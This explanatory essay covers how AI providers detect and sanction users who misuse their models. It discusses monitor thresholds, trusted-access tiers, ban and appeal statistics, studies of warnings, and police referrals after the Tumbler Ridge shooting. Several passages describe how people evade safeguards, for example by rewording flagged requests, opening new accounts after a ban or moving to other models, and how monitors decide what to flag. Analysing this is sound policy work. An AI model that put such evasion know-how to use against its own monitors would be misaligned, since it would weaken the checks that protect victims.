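In the earlier example of a two-stage monitor, about one in a thousand first-stage flags was correct. At that level of suspicion, even the stricter boundary would do more harm than good, so the provider should run only the second check. About 15% of the flags that remained after the second stage were correct. This is enough to justify the stricter boundary, but a ban would still do more harm than doing nothing.

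In the 30% row, a ban is better than doing nothing, so a provider with no other sanction would ban him, as it would at any probability above about 21%. A provider that could also move the boundary would not ban him until the probability passed about 62%. The two providers have the same evidence and care equally about victims and innocent users, but the one with an intermediate step bans far fewer people.

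Nobody knows these numbers precisely. The estimate of H might be a hundred times too high or too low, and a provider can measure the accuracy of its flags only on the cases it reviews. An attacker may also move to another provider's model, in which case both the boundary and the ban prevent less harm than the example assumes. A provider that counts only its own losses will underestimate the harm from both attacks and wrongful bans, because the victims of an attack are often strangers to it, and a wrongful ban loses it one subscription but harms the user much more.

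The signals providers say they use correspond roughly to p and H. Microsoft scores an account by how often its monitors find harmful content, how severe it is, and whether the behaviour seems intentional. Repeated attempts to get past the safeguards raise the score. OpenAI may act even against dual-use requests when it sees signs of malicious intent or a pattern of escalation, such as repeated attempts to combine several software flaws into one attack.

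### Suspicion that fades, and cases that skip steps

Suspicion should fall if time passes and nothing more happens. Suppose a real attacker has a 70% chance of triggering another flag in any month, and an innocent user has a 10% chance. If the man starts at 15% and a month passes without a flag, the probability that he is an attacker falls to 5.6%:

(0.15 × 0.3) / (0.15 × 0.3 + 0.85 × 0.9)

The probability is 1.9% after two quiet months and about 0.2% after four. With the figures above, the stricter boundary is worth imposing only when the probability is above about 0.3%, so the provider should lift it after four quiet months.

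Anthropic has a rule of this kind for its enhanced filters, which it removes after a period with few or no violations, according to the copy on Diffchecker. A quiet period is weaker evidence than the calculation suggests, though, because an attacker who knows he has been restricted may wait or move to another account. It makes sense to let suspicion of weapons work fade more slowly than suspicion of spam, since a mistake about weapons work could be much worse.

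The same reasoning explains why a provider may skip the early steps in severe cases. If the man could do $20 million of damage, with the rest of the example unchanged, a ban would be better than a stricter boundary once the probability passed about 0.17%. Microsoft gives most customers a chance to explain or fix the problem, but makes an exception for severe or recurring abuse. OpenAI may completely block an end user when it is highly confident that they violated its policies.

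But taken literally, the rule would require a provider to ban about 600 people to stop one attacker, based on a probability that nobody can estimate that precisely. Suspending the account immediately and then having a human review it seems better. This stops the possible attack almost as well, and an innocent user gets his access back. It works only if the review is quick and the provider can undo the suspension.

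### Trusted access as a way out

In the example, a stricter boundary cost an innocent user an assumed $50. That may be about right for a student, but it could be far too low for a penetration tester, because the boundary blocks the tasks she does for a living. OpenAI accepts that restricting accounts is "a coarse tool" in a dual-use field and says this is why it has expanded trusted access. Verifying the tester's identity makes misuse less likely, and letting her do the blocked tasks again removes most of her loss.

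OpenAI intends its cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, for authorised defensive work. The programme has two tiers, Blue and Red. With the settings that Blue gives verified defenders, GPT-6 Astra completed 92% of exploit-demonstration tasks, up from 2.4%. On red-teaming tasks, which involve attacking a system, with permission, to test it, the rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. For the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, the rates rose from 5% to 90% on exploit demonstrations and from 8% to 66% on red-teaming.

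The model is the same in both conditions, so the gap measures how much the ordinary safeguards block. They block nearly all of this work for everyone who hasn't joined, including honest defenders. Some limits remain even with Daybreak Blue switched on. In a broader test of arbitrary cybersecurity requests, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of them with Blue on. None of these figures measures how many attackers manage to join or take over a member's account.

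To reduce the risk from stolen accounts, OpenAI gives individual members only standard access unless they switch on stronger account security. It also ties each Blue approval to a particular person or service, organisation, model and product, and requires a separate approval for Red. Another programme, Trusted Access for Biology Research, gives vetted organisations more help with dual-use biology.

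Anthropic has a similar scheme for security professionals, the *Cyber Verification Program*, which replaced a single level of access with three tiers in October 2026.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
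| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews currently take longer | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

An individual who applies for Defense Access needs an official photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Red Team Access requires much more. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a software flaw. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, two or more testers with professional certificates, and recent evidence of work for a client. The organisation must also declare that it runs background checks and has certain security controls. These requirements make it harder for a criminal to pose as a tester, but they also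 shut out some honest people, such as skilled testers who apply as individuals and can get only Defense Access.

Even in the highest tier, Anthropic forbids extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose. It normally requires members to let it retain their data to look for misuse, so a tester may have to give up some privacy to get more capability. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw the access if it sees violations. A provider can therefore return a verified user to ordinary access as an additional sanction, without closing her account.

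Approval normally covers only work on the member's own systems. A company that wants to use its access to serve customers must apply separately, and Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products in which customers write their own prompts. The coding firm in the invented case could therefore use the programme to test its own servers, but it couldn't pass those abilities on to the man.

Anthropic does not yet offer biologists an equivalent of the tester's route. It says that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development because the model still redirects dual-use questions to Opus 5, but it has promised biologists trusted access.

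### Acting against one end user

The man shares the coding firm's account with its other customers, whom the example has so far ignored. If the firm has 5,000 customers and a week's suspension would cost each of them $100, suspending the firm would cost the other 4,999 about $500,000 in total, or 25 times the $20,000 of damage the man might do. The suspension would be unjustified even if the provider were certain he was an attacker.

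A safety identifier solves this problem if the deployer attaches the same code to all of the man's requests. The provider can then add up the flags on that code and reject only the requests that carry it. OpenAI also lets the deployer send warnings and deactivation notices about an identifier to the deployer's own support or investigations staff, who can identify the customer.

Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* likewise lets deployers choose whether to send such codes, and says the codes help Anthropic locate violations more precisely. It advises deployers to warn, throttle or suspend repeat violators. A deployer that does this early may never reach the provider's threshold.

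The codes work only if each user keeps the same one. OpenAI notes that they don't carry over between its APIs or between sessions, so the deployer has to send the same code each time. Otherwise one user can look like several, each with too few flags to attract attention. For visitors who haven't logged in, OpenAI suggests using a code for the session instead, but a returning visitor may then get a new code with no earlier flags attached.

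Correcting a mistake is also difficult, because OpenAI cannot currently unblock an individual identifier. The deployer could presumably issue a new identifier to a customer it believes is innocent, but a dishonest deployer could do the same for a guilty one. If an organisation's violations continue, OpenAI may respond by cutting off the whole organisation, which also gives honest deployers a strong reason to police their users.

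### China's legal version

In China, the law requires providers to act against users who break it. The central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) have applied to services for the public in mainland China since 15 August 2023. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers a user engaging in illegal activities must respond with measures that include warnings, limits on functions, and suspension or termination of the service. It must also store the relevant records and report to the authorities. Article 15 requires providers to set up a complaints process and disclose how long they will take to respond.

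Article 14 resembles what American providers do voluntarily. It lists steps from mild to severe but doesn't require a provider to try them in that order. The duty to report covers illegal activity in general, which makes it broader than anything on the American companies' lists. The Measures also forbid content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image, so a provider may have to apply the same sanctions to political speech as to fraud.

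In its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* of February 2024, the national standards committee TC260 told providers to take measures such as suspending service when a user entered "illegal or unhealthy information" three times in a row or five times in one day. Providers were to do the same when a user was obviously trying to make the model generate such content.

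A fixed count is easy to understand and easy for a regulator to check, but it ignores severity, so five crude insults trigger the same response as five questions about explosives. It also penalises heavy use. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, and its errors are independent. Someone who sends 20 messages in a day has almost no chance of reaching five false flags, but someone who sends 200 has about a 5% chance. The risk would probably be higher for a novelist who spends the day on a violent chapter, because her messages resemble one another and a monitor that wrongly flags one will tend to flag the next.

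The national standard that followed, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), drops the numbers and lets each provider choose its own. Since the standard took effect on 1 November 2025, providers have had to set a rule and announce it to users. The rule must provide for measures such as suspension when a user enters forbidden content many times in succession, or "a certain number of times" in one day.

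This change first appeared in a draft of May 2024. *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?* (Geopolitechs, 2024) described it as a relaxation and explained that the draft was a recommended standard, which companies don't have to follow. The final version is also a recommended standard, as its code, GB/T, indicates. Even so, a provider that must register its service has good reason to comply, because the standard is meant to support the authorities' work on registration and testing. A provider that follows it can choose a threshold to suit its users and its monitor's error rate. But it has to announce the rule, and if it announces the exact number, abusers will know how many attempts they can make each day.

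## Do warnings and bans work, and how often do they hit innocent users?

A provider will sometimes ban innocent users, whatever threshold it sets. Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans, how many appeals it receives and how many bans it reverses in each six-month period. The earliest figures are in *Platform Security* (2025), and later ones are in *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), which Anthropic updated in January and July 2026. The percentages in the table are calculated from Anthropic's rounded totals.

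| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Appeals as share of bans | Reversals as share of appeals | Reversals as share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

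Bans rose almost eightfold and reversals about 25-fold between the last two periods. About 11% of appeals succeeded in the first half of 2026, up from about 3% a year earlier.

### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

Neither the 11% nor the 0.4% measures the share of bans that were mistakes. The 0.4% would equal that share only if every wrongly banned user had appealed and won, but at least 96 of every 100 banned accounts drew no appeal. Someone who had used Claude twice, for example, may have opened a different chatbot instead of appealing.

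The 42,000 reversals are therefore closer to a minimum count of wrongful bans. If the other bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, Anthropic wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts in six months. The true number is probably well below that, because users who did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal than spammers do. But it could be higher if reviewers often reject valid appeals, since the reversal rate doesn't count those mistakes.

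A false-positive rate is even further out of reach, because it would also require the number of harmless users.

Many bans may have nothing to do with misuse. Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) lists grounds for a ban, including opening an account from an unsupported location and being under 18. A 17-year-old who uses Claude for homework breaks the rules without harming anyone, and should lose an appeal. Anthropic's ban totals don't separate such cases from fraud or hacking.

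The Chinese news article *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (新智元, 2026) takes the low success rate of appeals as a sign that Anthropic would rather ban ten thousand innocent people than miss one offender. It assumes that most people who appeal are serious users, such as developers. That may be true, but Anthropic forbids the use of Claude in China, so a Chinese developer with an honest purpose may still have broken that rule.

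### What might explain the jump in 2026?

Anthropic gives no reason for the jump, and the growth in its stated grounds for bans can't explain it. The 2025 pages list only the usage policy, while the 2026 pages add the terms of service and the regional restrictions. The longer list already accompanied the figures for late 2025, before the jump, when bans stood at 1.45 million.

People who open accounts in bulk probably received some of the 11.4 million bans. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers for training their own models, but it would take 475 operations of that size to reach the total. By April, Anthropic had also begun asking some users to verify their identity, which may have exposed accounts that earlier checks missed.

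The share of bans that were appealed hardly changed as bans increased, going from 3.6% to 3.5%. If most of the additional bans had removed automatically created accounts, that share should have fallen, because a spammer with thousands of accounts has little reason to appeal the loss of one. The additional bans therefore seem to have affected real people about as often as before, unless the owners of fake accounts also appeal in bulk.

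EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports, from Anthropic's filing for a share sale, that customers who broke its rules brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. This gives Anthropic a financial reason to be lenient with them, so it doesn't help explain the jump.

The published totals also don't explain why a higher share of appeals succeeded. More of the bans may have been mistakes, or Anthropic's reviewers may have become more willing to reverse them.

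Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) can't settle the question, because it covers only May to December 2025 and only some features of Claude.ai. Its overview mentions classifiers built on Claude and software that compares uploaded images with databases of known child abuse images, but gives no error rates for either.

### Documented mistakes and what they cost

On 5 June 2026, OpenAI suspended some users because of a bug in its software. The company did not say how many, according to the news article *OpenAI Admits Bug Behind Incorrect Account Suspensions and Begins Restoring Affected Users*. The status history in Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026) shows that OpenAI restored access in under three hours and emailed users about their subscriptions where necessary. Pingoru's page of the same title lists the incident as open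 for almost 17 hours, perhaps because repairing subscriptions and credits took longer than restoring logins.

Testing the monitor would not have revealed this mistake, because the monitor didn't cause it. A provider that wants to know how often it punishes innocent users has to check both the software that detects misuse and the software that carries out suspensions.

The incident also disrupted Codex on the web, in the command line and in a code editor, all of which depend on the same login, so a developer could lose both the chatbot and his coding tool. Later that month, OpenAI wrongly cancelled a small number of subscriptions and took about ten hours to fix the problem, according to OpenAI's *Small Number of Users Have Incorrectly Cancelled Subscription* (2026).

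Complaints from individual users are harder to check. In February, PiunikaWeb (2026) collected several from Reddit, where subscribers paying Anthropic $200 a month said it had banned them without warning. One said they were banned just after paying for 12 months and had built only an app to track their own usage. The article suggests that Anthropic was acting against people who used their subscriptions outside its own apps. If so, the bans may have followed its terms, but they had little to do with preventing harm.

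A ban on a whole company can do much more damage. BestHub, a technology site, describes an agricultural technology firm whose automated work stopped when Anthropic banned the organisation. According to this second-hand report, the firm kept accruing API charges and received a renewal invoice the next day. It appealed through the same online form that free users fill in, and had no reply after 36 hours. The firm's founder believed that a violation on one account had triggered the ban for everyone. BestHub also reports that Belo, a Latin American financial technology company, lost more than 60 Claude accounts overnight.

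A provider could spare innocent customers much of this damage without restoring suspects' access to the model. It could stop charging suspects while their appeals are open, and let them read and export their stored work. These measures would do little to help an attacker, unless the stored work was itself part of the attack.

### What a fair appeal needs

Anthropic lets banned users ask for a review, but its published totals don't show how long reviews take or whether a person makes the decision. Both matter to a wrongly banned user, as does knowing what the provider thinks they did.

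An innocent user who isn't given a reason can't answer the accusation. If the man with the coding assistant hears only that he "violated our policies", he won't know to send his testing contract. Users of other online services often complain about this. heise online's *DSA Report* describes 3,321 submissions to Germany's complaints office for online platforms in 2025, of which 2,033 concerned possible violations of the EU's Digital Services Act. The main grievances were poorly justified account suspensions and unexplained removals of content.

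Giving a very detailed reason for a ban could help an attacker avoid the monitor next time. A reasonable compromise is to name the rule, the date and the conversation, but withhold the monitor's scores and thresholds. The man would then know that his request about the server caused the ban, but not which words triggered the flag.

The reviewer should be a person who did not make the original decision, because software similar to the original monitor is likely to repeat its mistake. Human review of every appeal looks affordable even at Anthropic's recent volume. Its 398,000 appeals come to about 2,200 a day, and at ten minutes each they would occupy about 46 people working eight-hour days. Reviewing all 11.4 million bans before imposing them would take about 1,300 people. A provider that can't afford that could still do so for bans on organisations and long-standing paying customers, which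 are the most likely to cause serious disruption.

A deadline for deciding appeals matters because the harm grows with each day of waiting. OpenAI's suspensions for suspicious cybersecurity activity last seven days, so an appeal that succeeds on the eighth day comes after the suspension has ended. A provider that misses the deadline could restore limited access, perhaps with the stricter refusal boundary, while it finishes the review.

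### Do warnings change behaviour?

Wrongful bans would be easier to accept if sanctions reliably reduced misuse. Anthropic's totals only count sanctions, so they don't show whether misuse fell afterwards. Three field studies from Twitter and Pornhub give some idea of how people respond to warnings, but none followed people after a ban.

Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues, in *Short of Suspension*, tested whether a threat of suspension reduces hateful language. In summer 2020 they identified recently created Twitter accounts that had used hateful terms, and waited for Twitter to suspend some of them. They then randomly assigned 4,327 followers of 27 suspended users to a control group or to one of six warnings. Each of these followers had used hateful terms in at least 3% of their own tweets. Each warning was a public tweet telling the recipient that someone they followed had been suspended and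 that the same could happen to them.

In the week after a single warning from a stranger with about 100 followers, the share of hateful tweets fell by 0.7 percentage points from an average of about 7%, a relative drop of 10%. There was no detectable effect over the longer term. Warnings that stressed what users would lose if suspended seemed to work least well, so the messages may have worked more by making people think about their language than by frightening them. A warning from Twitter itself might have had a larger effect, or it might have provoked a backlash.

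*Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) reports a six-week experiment on Twitter that tried to stop people before they posted. Half of the 219,052 users saw a prompt whenever they were about to send a reply that an algorithm judged offensive. The prompt let them edit the reply, delete it or send it anyway.

People sent 69% of these replies unchanged, revised 22% and cancelled 9%. The prompted group posted 6.4% fewer offensive replies than the control group, without posting fewer replies in total. The prompts seem to have had some lasting influence, since 12.9% fewer people in the prompted group went on to write a fifth offensive reply. But users paid less attention to each successive prompt. Twitter employed all three researchers and funded the study, though random assignment and the large sample make the small effect credible.

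*reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) covers the behaviour closest to serious misuse of a chatbot. From February 2021, people in the UK who searched Pornhub for terms linked to child sexual abuse saw a warning that such material is illegal, with details of a confidential helpline. In March 2022 the project added a simple chatbot with prewritten answers. Almost 82% of the sessions with a warning had only one, a possible sign, according to the evaluation, that people stopped searching.

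That figure is weak evidence by itself, because many people would have searched only once anyway. In the Twitter experiment, 62% of the control group, who saw no prompts, wrote only one offensive reply in six weeks.

A better test came when the project switched the chatbot off for most of July 2023. The share of all searches that triggered a warning was 0.101% in July 2021, before the chatbot, 0.080% in July 2022, with it, and 0.0875% in July 2023, without it. The chatbot could therefore have reduced the share by about 20%, using 2021 as the baseline, or about 8%, using 2023. The smaller figure seems more plausible because the share was lower in 2023 than in 2021 even without the chatbot. Neither comparison is a randomised experiment, and the project had also changed the wording of the warning in 2023.

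Few people sought help. The chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times, and 1,656 users asked it for more information about the helpline's services, about one for every 1,700 appearances. The project has no data from before the first warning, so it can't isolate the warning's effect. It also counted browser sessions rather than people, and its data don't show whether those who stopped searching had gone to another site.

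### What carries over to language models

Warnings probably work best on people who are acting on impulse or don't know the rule. Twitter's prompt was meant for users who post in anger and regret it later. Some chatbot users are like that, such as a man who asks for his former partner's address after an argument, and a warning might stop a few of them. A fraudster who has planned for weeks already knows he is doing wrong, so a 6% or 10% reduction in insults is poor evidence that a warning would stop him.

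Annotators judged 95% of the tweets that met Twitter's criteria for a prompt to be toxic, so few prompts went to innocent users. A monitor for rare misuse is wrong much more often, so most of its warnings would go to innocent users. If those users respond as Twitter's did, they will pay less attention to each new warning. This is a good reason to save warnings for cases with stronger evidence.

Some people respond to a warning by hiding what they are doing. When Katsaros and colleagues examined 100 edited replies, 37 were less offensive than before, but in 18 the user had merely disguised a swear word, for example with asterisks. A user warned about a harmful request can likewise reword it. A provider should therefore judge a warning by whether the person stops seeking the harmful help, not by whether the monitor stops flagging them.

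Bans from language models are also less visible to other people. Yildirim and colleagues warned users that someone they followed had been suspended, and doubted that news about a stranger would work as well. Chatbot users generally don't follow one another, and a provider that announced whom it had banned would publicly shame innocent users as well as guilty ones. It could publish anonymous examples instead, though these experiments don't show that such examples deter anyone.

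Explaining a sanction looks more promising. Katsaros and colleagues cite research on Reddit in which users who received an explanation for a removed post were less likely to have later posts removed. A chatbot user who broke a rule by accident might learn from an explanation in the same way, so explanations, which make appeals fairer, could also prevent further violations.

### New accounts and other models

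A ban can stop an attacker without changing his mind, but only for as long as he stays out. In Redwood Research's example, an attacker needs 100 answers, and monitors would catch him about five times on average. If every detection led to a ban, and he needed five minutes to open each new account, the bans would delay him by about 25 minutes in total. The monitors would almost certainly catch him at least once, but that protects people only if one ban keeps him out.

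Banning one account may matter little to an organised group. In the operation that Anthropic attributed to the three Chinese companies, 24,000 accounts collected more than 16 million exchanges, an average of about 670 each. Closing one account would have removed a tiny part of the operation's capacity. To stop such a group, a provider has to find what the accounts have in common and close them together.

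Identity checks can make each new account harder to open if every account requires a different official document, since a person will run out of those sooner than email addresses. But honest users have to hand over their documents too, and a criminal may use a stolen identity. Closing linked accounts can also hit innocent users, since two people who share a payment card or an office network may have nothing to do with each other's requests.

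A banned user can also move to another provider, which may not know his history. Yildirim and colleagues raise the same concern about social networks, where a ban may reduce hate speech on one platform but send the person to a more radical one. The user could instead download an open-weight model and run it on his own computer, where no provider can warn or ban him.

A banned user who switches to a freely available model loses only what the provider's model could do better. That difference may be close to nothing for an ordinary scam email, but it could decide whether an attack succeeds if he needs to find an unknown flaw in a well-protected server. A ban is therefore most useful when the provider's model can do something that no freely available model can.

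## When should a provider tell the police?

A ban takes the model away from a dangerous user, but he can still hurt people without it. If he already has a gun and a target, somebody outside the company has to stop him, so the provider must decide whether to report him to the police. Reporting is the hardest response to undo. If the user turns out to have been writing a crime novel, the provider can restore his account within hours, but it can't undo a police visit to his home.

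### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a town of 2,700 people in British Columbia. She then killed five students and a teaching assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier.

*Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that OpenAI identified the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account in June 2025 while looking for "furtherance of violent activities". According to *B.C. officials "shocked" and "angry" after report details Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (Joveski, 2026), the magazine Mother Jones reported that she had discussed possible acts of violence, including a mass shooting at a shopping mall. OpenAI considered telling the RCMP, Canada's national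 police force, but its rule was to refer a user only when there was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. It banned the account but did not contact the police until after the shooting, because it had seen no credible or imminent planning.

About a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the account and disagreed about whether to call the police, according to press reports summarised in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* by Edelson, a law firm critical of OpenAI.

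The Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded OpenAI's ban with a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI found that account only after the police had named her, as its vice-president Ann O'Leary acknowledged in CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). She had opened it on the same device as the first, according to court documents described in NPR's *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (2026). People who were at the school are suing OpenAI, alleging that between June 2025 and the attack she asked ChatGPT more than 100 questions about explosives and modifying her guns, and that it treated them as routine.

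OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, and no court has tested these claims. If they are true, the failure after the ban was at least as serious as the decision not to call the police. A reviewer who saw the new questions alongside the history of the banned account would have had a much stronger reason to refer her to the police.

### Could a phone call have prevented it?

The government of British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*).

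The strongest evidence for this is that the police had already visited her home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. OpenAI knew about the violent conversations but presumably not about these visits, and the police did not know about the conversations. An officer who knew about both might well have acted.

But the same history shows the limits of police action, since she had access to a gun again by February. Nobody can know what officers would have done in June about an attack eight months away. A call would have improved the chances of preventing it, though it is impossible to estimate by how much.

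The case also shows a problem with requiring a risk to be imminent. Imminence is about how soon the harm will come, not how likely or severe it is. A therapist who is unsure about a patient can see him again next week and call the police if the danger has grown. A provider that finds the evidence too weak to report but bans the user anyway can't gather more, at least if the ban works.

### How OpenAI decides now

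OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April 2026. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to Turki (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*. Days later the company described its procedure in *Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, 2026).

In the earlier example, a man tells ChatGPT one evening that he wants to hurt his former partner and asks the next day how to find out where someone works. If an automated system flags him, a trained reviewer reads the conversation and the surrounding messages and looks for any pattern in his behaviour over time. The reviewer can dismiss the case, find a violation or escalate it. OpenAI bans users who break its rules on violence, bans their other accounts and tries to stop them from opening new ones.

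If a case shows signs of serious real-world harm, staff investigate it further and assess the risk using structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when the conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others, and it may do so even if the user hasn't stated all three of a target, a means and a time. The man has mentioned a target but no weapon or date, so his case could still qualify under these criteria.

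Much of this procedure is older than the shooting. According to Gizmodo, an earlier OpenAI policy already had people review conversations about harming others and allowed them to report imminent threats. OpenAI also still requires that a risk be imminent and credible. Yet according to Giansante's *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*, OpenAI told the Canadian government that, after recent changes, it would report exchanges like Van Rootselaar's. Since the key words of the test are the same, most of the difference must lie in how staff apply it.

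Outsiders have no good way to check this. British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI in February for its policies and the shooter's interactions with ChatGPT, and in September ordered the company to produce them. OpenAI is challenging the order in court, as The Canadian Press reported in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

### Telling a parent or a friend

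Some users need help from someone closer to them than the police. If an adult says he wants to kill himself, ChatGPT directs him to a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in the UK, as OpenAI explains in an earlier post. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can't read the conversations, but OpenAI may notify them if its systems and reviewers see possible signs of acute distress. It tells them only what they need to keep the teenager safe. In April OpenAI also promised a "trusted contact" feature, which would let an adult choose someone to receive such notices.

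Since July 2026, OpenAI has also alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. A parent can lock away a gun or arrange a doctor's appointment without involving the police. But an alert can endanger a teenager who is writing about violence by that parent, so a reviewer should read the conversation before the alert is sent.

The notices also have to reach the family. Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, covered a report in October that found the notices had not arrived. The report concerned suicide rather than violence, but an alert that fails can be worse than none, because a family that relies on it may watch less closely.

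### Two hundred referrals in three months

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI said in a post titled "Community safety report and new protections for teens" that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter, or a little over two a day.

The number is hard to interpret. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI did not say how many referrals led to an arrest, which countries they went to or how many it had made in earlier quarters. A company could make 200 referrals with either a good threshold or a poor one. To judge OpenAI's threshold, one would need to know how many referrals the police found credible and how many attackers had used ChatGPT without being referred.

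OpenAI said its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to news reports of two cases. One was a cyberstalking case in Florida. In the other, authorities in Brazil accused a 36-year-old farmer of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI alerted the FBI, which alerted Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held him for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

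These dates put his arrest at about 20 June, so his case can't be one of the third quarter's 200. His lawyer says he is not guilty and that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, this was a serious omission, whether or not he is guilty. The replies could show that the conversation was fiction, or that the model had introduced an idea that he then repeated. A provider that reports someone should hand over both sides of the relevant exchange.

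Police seldom contact the provider first in an emergency. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* reports 28 emergency requests for user data from governments in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's referrals to police in the third quarter came at about 14 times that rate. Police therefore learn of most of these threats only if the provider notices them.

### Ending the chat and pausing the account

The October post also announced milder steps, to begin within weeks. ChatGPT will be able to close a conversation automatically when the user seems fixated on violence or seriously hurting someone. After several such closures, OpenAI may temporarily pause the account (Constantin, *ChatGPT teen safety*, 2026). OpenAI is still developing notices to parents about these pauses. When recent chats contain warning signs, ChatGPT will also be more careful with information that someone could misuse (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI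 Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026).

A pause has an advantage over a ban in uncertain cases. If the user comes back to the same account, the provider can read his new messages alongside the old ones, but it may not recognize a banned user who returns under another name.

Software may wrongly end conversations that are harmless. A novelist can fixate on violence for months, and so can a person with unwanted thoughts about hurting a child, who may be frightened of the thoughts and have no wish to act on them. OpenAI has not defined its warning signs. It has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, and the number of chats it ended by mistake would be one of the most useful figures to include.

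### Child abuse images, where the law decides

Providers report child sexual abuse far more often than planned violence. Section 2258A of title 18 of the US Code requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know of it, but doesn't require them to search for it. The reports go to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit organisation that makes them available to the police. In the first half of 2026 OpenAI sent 126,597 reports, or about 700 a day, and Anthropic sent 15,079.

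A legal duty explains part of the gap between Anthropic's child-abuse reports and the two violence referrals a day, but the type of evidence probably matters as much. Of Anthropic's reports, 12,614 (84%) came from hash matching, in which software converts an image into a short code and compares it with the codes of known abuse images. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new abuse images. Only 193 (1.3%) concerned conduct such as grooming, trafficking or an imminent risk to a child.

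OpenAI's 2024 report under the EU's Digital Services Act describes a similar process, in which a human moderator checks whether a suspected image is illegal before the company reports it. The moderator can usually tell by looking at the image, but someone reviewing a violent conversation has to predict what a stranger will do, and the conversation itself may be legal.

The large number of child-safety reports is weak evidence that a similar reporting duty would work for violence. Suppose a law punished providers for every threat they failed to report but not for false reports. In the earlier example, two-stage monitoring left 86 correct flags and 500 wrong ones a day, and a cautious provider might send all 586 to the police.

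### Poisons and biological weapons

OpenAI's handling of biological questions has been closer to its handling of Van Rootselaar. In July 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that, the previous summer, hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons (Pearl, 2026, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*). Experts who later reviewed the exchanges judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". The users lost their accounts, but reportedly nobody told the authorities.

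OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the questions concerned poisons, and that it refers such cases when it considers them credible real-world dangers. Many of these users may have been curious or writing fiction. But a ban does little to stop a user who already has an accurate answer from acting on it.

A provider would also struggle to justify using the same threshold for a poison that might kill one person and a pathogen that might kill thousands. If one attack would do a thousand times as much harm as another, it is worth reporting at roughly a thousandth of the probability. Redwood Research's 2024 proposal reflects this reasoning in its FBI referrals and its limit of three open investigations. If only one in 50 of 300 users were seriously seeking such a weapon, the provider would make six referrals and exceed that limit.

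### Should the threshold be lower?

Giansante, writing for a Canadian internet policy clinic in May 2026, argues that companies shouldn't set the threshold for telling the police themselves. She notes that banks must report suspected money laundering and health professionals must report patients who seem to pose a serious threat, but no clear Canadian law requires an AI company to report a dangerous user. She thinks companies that face no consequences for a wrong decision will tend to do nothing. Eby also considers it unacceptable for companies to decide alone.

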